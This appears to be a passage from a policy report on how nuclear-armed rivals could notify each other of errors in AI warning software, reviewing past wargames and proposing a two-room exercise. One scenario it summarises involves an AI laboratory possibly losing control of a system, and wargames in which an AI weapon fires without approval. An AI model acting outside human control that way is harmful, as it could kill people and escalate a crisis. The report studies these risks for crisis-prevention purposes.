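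Reviews could make it harder for a state to falsely claim an AI error. A state that reports an error could keep a sealed record of what its system produced and when officers found the error, and later show its rival a version with the secrets removed. This would be imperfect evidence, since a government could forge the record. A state that reported the same kind of error three times in a year would have to show that it had taken the faulty system out of use, or expect its rival to stop believing its reports.

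Embarrassment makes it hard even for honest governments to admit a mistake. After the aircraft collision near Hainan in 2001, the United States and China spent days negotiating the wording of an American letter before China released the American crew. The letter said that the United States was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for landing without permission, but it didn't accept blame for the collision. A government could send a notice containing only facts while diplomats were still arguing over an apology. Governments could also agree to keep notices confidential for a time, though news of a visible military move would probably reach the press anyway.

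The need for secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because a rival may be able to exploit the cause of an error. If China learned that a certain pattern of vehicle movements made American software wrongly report a missile dispersal, it could reproduce the pattern to cause a false alert or to teach American officers to ignore real ones. That is a good reason to leave the cause out of the notice, but not to stay silent about the bombers, which the rival can see.

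### Errors that the sender has not noticed

The procedure starts when someone discovers the error. Until then, the sender believes the false assessment and thinks its own alert is justified. Xiao warns that when governments distrust each other, they may have little time or information to tell a technical failure from an intentional attack. That applies to the country whose software failed as well as to its rival.

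The state that would receive a notice of error should also be able to start the exchange. If China saw American bombers disperse for no apparent reason, its duty officer could send a standard message asking whether an error might be involved. That would give American officers a reason to trace the order back to its source, which they might otherwise not have until the next scheduled review of the intelligence.

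A state that is raising its alert level could also explain why, even when it is sure of its facts. The United States might tell China that it has dispersed its bombers because it believes Chinese missile launchers have left their bases. If the launchers are still in their garages, China would know that the Americans had made a mistake, perhaps before anyone in Washington did. The Americans would have little reason to believe a denial alone, since a country preparing an attack would also deny moving its launchers. But China could open the garage doors when an American satellite was due to pass over, and the Americans could compare the pictures with their original assessment.

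Intelligence agencies would resist explaining an alert to a rival, because the explanation would reveal what they think they know. It would reveal less if it stayed general and left out the source. Even then, some sources would be too sensitive to risk, and a rival that was preparing an attack could learn which of its preparations had escaped notice. Leaders would have to weigh these risks against the chance that the rival could correct a dangerous mistake within the hour.

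## Exercises for emergencies caused by AI

No government appears to have rehearsed telling a nuclear rival that its own software has made a mistake. A first attempt would probably go badly. The duty officer might find that nobody had signed the standing permission to send a notice, or that the only translator was off duty. An exercise could reveal such problems before a crisis.

Exercises are a good way to find missing authority, contacts and procedures, because a single run can show that a step doesn't work. They give poor estimates of the chance of war, because human players know that nobody will die and the share of games that end in fighting depends heavily on the design, as it does in simulations run by language models.

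War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes teaching and exploratory games from analytic ones, which designers run many times under controlled conditions to test a hypothesis. Most exercises on AI emergencies have been one-off events, which can suggest problems but can't measure how common they are.

### What existing exercises have tested

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has run the exercise that comes closest to testing how nuclear rivals would communicate in an emergency caused by AI. On 18 February 2026, diplomats, policy experts and technologists met in Geneva and worked through a crisis among four fictional nuclear-armed countries. IST's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes how damage to undersea cables first cut internet and secure military links. More technical failures followed over several turns, and participants had to act on unreliable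 and incomplete information.

As the links failed, participants found it harder to tell deliberate deception from an accidental fault. Some tried social media and public addresses, but these also raised doubts about credibility. Intermediaries could confirm that a message was genuine, but they might take too long. IST describes these findings as preliminary and doesn't report how many people took part or how many mistakes they made.

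IST concludes that leaders need more resilient links and promotes one called CATALINK. The exercise only weakly supports that conclusion because its designers had broken the ordinary links, so it couldn't show whether leaders would have answered if those links had worked. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, told the same workshop that even the most resilient link will fail if one side hesitates to respond. IST reports no fault in an AI decision system in this scenario.

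IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an earlier simulation of an AI emergency, held in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played American agencies and foreign governments, including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system, followed by signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. Exercises are good at finding such gaps, but IST doesn't report any test of a communication link between the rivals.

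Two days later, IST gathered more than 60 officials and experts to discuss AI in NC3. The scenario set, *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, describes four possible worlds with different amounts of AI and regulation, and includes questions for participants about strategic warning, targeting and decision support. In one world, AI hallucinations have already caused nuclear near-misses over Ukraine and Taiwan. These errors are part of the background, so participants don't have to discover one or explain it to a rival. The same is broadly true of IST's older tabletop exercise, in which players trusted human sources more than machines.

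The best-documented wargame with an AI fault comes from Stanford University's Hoover Institution. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a confrontation near Taiwan, where Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group. The president had a new AI defence system that could pick targets and fire with or without a human's approval.

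In the first of two moves, teams recommended rules for using the system. In the second, it fired on the boats and killed Chinese fishermen, and the teams had to respond. The researchers randomly varied the system's stated accuracy (70–85 or 95–99 per cent), the crew's training and China's reaction. Only China's reaction had a significant effect on the teams' choices. This suggests that publishing an error rate may not make officials more careful, but only about two dozen teams would have seen each accuracy figure, too few to detect a modest effect.

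In the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a version of this game from the Chinese side. In the game, congressional staffers and China specialists advised President Xi on a similar system, which had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Every group chose to keep a human in the loop, but the system fired on an American ship anyway. The malfunction was scripted, so it doesn't show that human approval would fail. In the earlier version, too, the president used the weapon regardless of what the teams recommended.

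The American teams learned immediately that the system had malfunctioned, China's response was written in advance, and diplomacy was only one option on a list. Nobody had to find the fault, send a notice or persuade a sceptical opponent.

A role-play in unofficial US-Chinese talks came closer to combining an AI fault with the problem of explaining it. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), an unnamed former American official describes a scenario set in two imaginary countries. A weapon from one country kills a pilot from the other, and the first country tries to prove that an algorithm was at fault. The participants quickly recognised that "nobody's going to believe either side". The official says this persuaded the Chinese participants that they had to discuss details as well as general principles.

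This is useful evidence that disbelief would be a problem, but it comes from one participant's recollection. The account doesn't mention a communication link, a deadline or a notification procedure, so it is unclear whether any of these would have helped.

| Exercise | Was there an AI fault? | Did rivals have to communicate? |
|---|---|---|
| IST in Geneva, 2026 | None reported | Yes, over failing links |
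| IST's AI crisis simulation, 2025 | Possibly, at an AI laboratory | No test of a link reported |
| IST's NC3 scenarios, 2025 | Only in the background | No |
| Hoover's US-China game | Yes, a weapon fired by mistake | No, the rival followed a script |
| Unofficial US-Chinese role-play | Yes, an algorithm killed a pilot | One side had to explain, but no link or procedure was reported |

Other exercises have covered different AI emergencies. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 tabletop exercise in which members of Congress dealt with AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes a session with 14 technology executives. AI companies have rehearsed for a public revolt after a disaster, according to *OpenAI Wargaming Response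 in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026). None of these exercises seems to have tested how one nuclear power would tell another about its own error.

### A proposed exercise in two rooms

The following design would test the AI fault and the notice together. Two teams play the leaders of imaginary nuclear-armed countries, A and B, in separate rooms. A's software will make the mistake. Only the referees know what is happening in both rooms.

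Each team has five players. A leader sets the alert level, a military commander moves the forces, an intelligence officer reads incoming reports, and a duty officer runs the link to the other country. The fifth player is a technical expert who can check the software. Each check takes 15 minutes of crisis time, so the team has to decide which claims are worth checking. Observers can see whether the leader listens to the expert.

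The game has six turns of 20 minutes, each representing one hour. The link carries only text, and each message takes half an hour of crisis time to arrive because it has to be translated. The alert levels are 0 (normal), 1 (extra surveillance), 2 (bombers dispersed), 3 (missile launchers out of their bases), 4 (ready to fire within minutes) and 5 (attack).

| Turn | What A's team learns | What B's team learns |
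|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ships from the two countries have collided. A's software produces several accurate summaries | Ships have collided. A's bases look normal |
| 2 | The software reports, with 85 per cent confidence, that B's missile launchers have left their bases. The source images are available on request, and one has the wrong date | Nothing new. B's launchers are still in their garages |
| 3 | A regional commander has dispersed eight bombers because of the report | Satellites show eight of A's bombers taking off |
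| 4 | Satellites show any change in B's forces. If the team hasn't found the wrong date, the referees reveal it | B's analysts see a 60 per cent chance that A is preparing to attack |
| 5 | Satellites again show B's forces | One of A's submarines has left port, on what is really a routine patrol |
| 6 | If A has recalled its bombers, one must land elsewhere to refuel | Any returning bombers land, but one is missing |

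The bombers take off even if A's team distrusts the report. Without this rule, a careful team would end the crisis in turn 2 and nobody would test the link. The referees should first ask the team what it would have ordered, to learn whether it believed the software. The submarine and the missing bomber give B reasons to doubt an honest explanation.

IST asked participants in its NC3 workshop not to "fight the scenario", that is, to accept its premises. That makes sense for a discussion of possible futures. In this exercise, players should accept the political background but feel free to challenge any data, because the exercise partly tests whether they doubt false reports.

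### The comparison group

The organisers would randomly assign half the runs to use a notification procedure like the one proposed earlier. In those runs, the duty officer could send a standard notice without asking the leader, and the other side would have to acknowledge it promptly. The remaining runs would have the same link, but the team would have to write its own message and get the leader's approval.

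All players should get the same general briefing on AI errors. If only the group that learns the procedure is told about them, its players might find the fault sooner because of the warning, and the organisers would wrongly credit the procedure.

A 2023 game described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is a useful model for this kind of comparison. The think tank randomly assigned 29 players, each with at least ten years of national-security experience, to separate rooms. All advised the same fictional country through three rounds against a scripted nuclear rival. The rooms differed only in whether the players knew how much AI the rival used.

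The two groups' choices in the first round did not differ significantly, and CSIS concluded that AI "does not pose risks on its own". The game could not support such a broad conclusion, because it tested how knowledge about a rival's AI affected players' choices, not what happens when AI fails. The players in each room also discussed the crisis together, so the 29 players provided much less evidence than 29 people deciding independently would have.

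### What to measure

Observers can record the four main results without deciding which team played well.

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Time to detect | Crisis time from the false report until someone on A's team says it may be wrong |
| Time to notify | Crisis time from that remark until A sends a message about the error |
| Belief | B's players privately write down the chance of an attack before the message, after it, and after seeing whether the bombers return |
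| Highest alert | The highest level either side reaches |

If the referees have to reveal the wrong date, they should record that the team missed the error instead of entering a detection time. They should also record the final alert level, because B may reach its highest level before any message arrives. In that case, the procedure could still help by lowering the alert sooner.

The records would also show how strongly each team responded to the other's alert, which was only assumed in the earlier feedback model. These measurements would cover only the exercise's players, but they could still help designers see where a crisis speeds up.

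Designers have to be careful with broader scores. Lamparth and colleagues counted collecting foreign intelligence as aggressive, although a team might do it to check a false report. They acknowledge that their classification is subjective. An alert scale is also subjective, so the organisers should publish the teams' actions along with the score.

The Hoover study's 48 teams would be enough for 24 runs of this exercise, 12 with the procedure and 12 without it, but an experiment of that size could detect only a large benefit. Suppose B lowered its alert in nine of the runs with the procedure and three of the runs without it. If the procedure made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. If the counts were eight and four, the chance would be about 22 per cent.

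Ministers and generals won't play 24 times, so students, junior officers and former officials could play most of the runs, and serving leaders could play one or two. The leaders' sessions would add little to the statistics, but they might show that a real minister refuses to let a duty officer send anything.

### Players who expect the fault

People invited to an exercise about AI emergencies will look for an AI error. They may notice a wrong date in a report within minutes, whereas real officers who had seen the software work well for years would have trusted the report. A team that rejects everything the software produces would also appear to do very well in the exercise, even though doing so would be dangerous in a real attack.

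The organisers can reduce this problem by preparing three versions and telling the players only that the software might be right or wrong. One is the version in the table. In another, B's launchers really have left their bases as a precaution after the collision, so dismissing the report is a mistake.

In the remaining version, A is secretly planning an attack and can use a false error notice to gain time. The exercise needs this version because A could easily exploit a procedure that made B believe every notice. Suppose B's players initially put the chance of attack at 50 per cent on average. If their estimate falls to 20 per cent in the honest version and 45 per cent in the deceptive one, the procedure is helping B distinguish honest notices from false ones. If it falls to 20 per cent in both, the procedure has only made B easier to deceive.

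Running each of the three versions 24 times would take 72 runs and 720 players. A smaller programme could start with the honest version and add a few deceptive runs, as long as the players know that both are possible. It would give less precise results, but it would still discourage people from treating every message as an innocent mistake.

No version of the exercise can reproduce the fear of a nuclear attack or the fatigue of a long crisis. The organisers could start it at two in the morning or give players other work. This would at least show whether the procedure still works when people are tired or distracted.

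### Secrecy and reluctant rivals

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to learn from official games. In 1983 the Pentagon ran Proud Prophet, a large war game about a conflict with the Soviet Union. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that the declassified account is still heavily redacted. Much of what the public knows about it comes from people who took part.

Governments can test how they would notify each other of an AI emergency without revealing secrets. Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), the players' briefing for its game, uses only public material, bans discussion of real plans and rules out attributing comments to individuals. Designers of a notification exercise could adopt the same rules and use an invented warning system. Each government could then repeat the game privately with its own software and share only the faults it found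 in the notification procedure.

Rivals may still refuse to take part. In 2022, CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* described China's military as unwilling to talk about AI risks. Both sides also have reason to fear revealing how they would behave in a war. An unnamed former official cited by DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans. Players who expect this may hide their real thresholds or exaggerate their resolve, which would make a joint game about escalation misleading as well as risky.

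A joint exercise between the United States and China should cover communication but not decisions about nuclear forces, so that neither side has to reveal what would make it raise its alert level. Officers from both countries could practise sending a notice, translating it, passing it to the right command and acknowledging it. Each country could rehearse its decisions about nuclear forces separately.

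Exercises can also cause the emergencies they are meant to prevent. In 1979 a training tape caused a false warning of attack, and in 1983 a NATO exercise coincided with a Soviet alert. Teams should use computers with no connection to live warning systems, mark every message as part of an exercise, and tell the rival beforehand if real forces will move.

### Making sure that lessons lead to changes

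Organisers can also ignore an inconvenient result. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise, the retired general playing the enemy sank much of the US fleet in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers put the ships back in the game and later restricted what the enemy could do. Restarting was reasonable, because many other participants still had things to test, but the general complained that the organisers had then scripted the outcome.

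An American cybersecurity exercise in June 2024 was more useful because it helped officials and companies learn whom to call at each other's organizations after an AI incident. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* describes a four-hour session, run by the government's cybersecurity agency, with more than 50 experts from governments and companies. The agency didn't disclose the scenario, but it planned to use the lessons in a playbook, which it published in January 2025.

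*Midway to Milliseconds*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends a central database of the US military's war games and formal measures of their effectiveness. The database would help planners notice that the same authority was missing in three exercises, but somebody would still have to grant it. For each fault, the organisers should name an official to fix it and set a deadline, then repeat the failed step in the next exercise to check, for example, that the duty officer can now send the notice.

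Outside researchers can help by publishing their materials. The Hoover Institution's Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative offers an open archive of games and data, so others can repeat the games or change them. For example, a Chinese university could run the two-room exercise with Chinese players and see whether they believed the notice as often as American players did.

### From unofficial talks to joint drills

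Unofficial dialogues are a good place to start these exercises because participants can discuss a failure without speaking for their governments. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of such talks on AI since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says five years of these talks laid the groundwork for the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi.

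Brookings has an interest in crediting its own talks, and nobody knows whether the leaders would have agreed without them. But ideas from the talks could plausibly reach governments. A participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that former officials "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. The American team also met Pentagon officials before the talks and planned to meet them again afterwards.

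These groups could run the two-room exercise with Chinese and American experts on opposite sides. It would be the best available test of whether Chinese readers would believe an American notice, and whether American readers would believe a Chinese one. It would also expose language problems before anyone has to draft a notice in ten minutes during a crisis. Shanahan, who took part in the Thailand talks, recalls that where Americans might say "system", the Chinese might say "platform", and that the two sides understood their differences only after writing down definitions.

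Meanwhile, the United States could practise with allies. Japanese officers could play B and receive notices in translation, which would test the form, the timing and the chain of people who have to pass the notice on. Because allies already trust each other, these drills would reveal little about whether a rival would believe a notice, but they would help the United States fix simple faults before a rival saw them.

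The United States and China could also start testing their links regularly. The Moscow hotline's hourly tests show only that a message gets through, but a slightly harder test could show that somebody is ready to act on it. Once a month, at an unannounced hour, an American duty officer could send a harmless text and ask the Chinese duty officer to confirm which command had received it. China would do the same the following week. If a reply normally took four minutes but once took three hours, both governments would have a specific fault to look for.

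After some months of this, they could send a practice notice about a fictional drone collision. It would use the same form and the same people, but involve no nuclear forces and reveal nothing about warning software. A later drill could include a mistake in the first notice for the sender to correct, and end with a joint review. The participants in the Thailand talks were already working on standards for investigating accidents, to give each side reason to trust that the other would find the cause and keep the faulty weapon out of use until it was repaired.

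The two militaries' Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, which held the November 2026 talks in Washington, could host such drills. The Chinese account of the talks, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), doesn't mention exercises. The AI incident dialogue proposed by Godek and Elmgren would also suit such drills, since it would include technical officials and company representatives.

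Rival militaries have held joint drills before. Between 2010 and 2013, NORAD and the Russian air force practised tracking a hijacked airliner across the North Pacific and handing over responsibility for it, in an exercise called Vigilant Eagle. The exercise worked partly because both sides feared hijackers and neither had to discuss its nuclear forces. It stopped in 2014 after Russia seized Crimea. A dispute over Taiwan would probably stop joint US-Chinese exercises too, so the two countries would need a separate agreement to keep testing their communications link if that happened.
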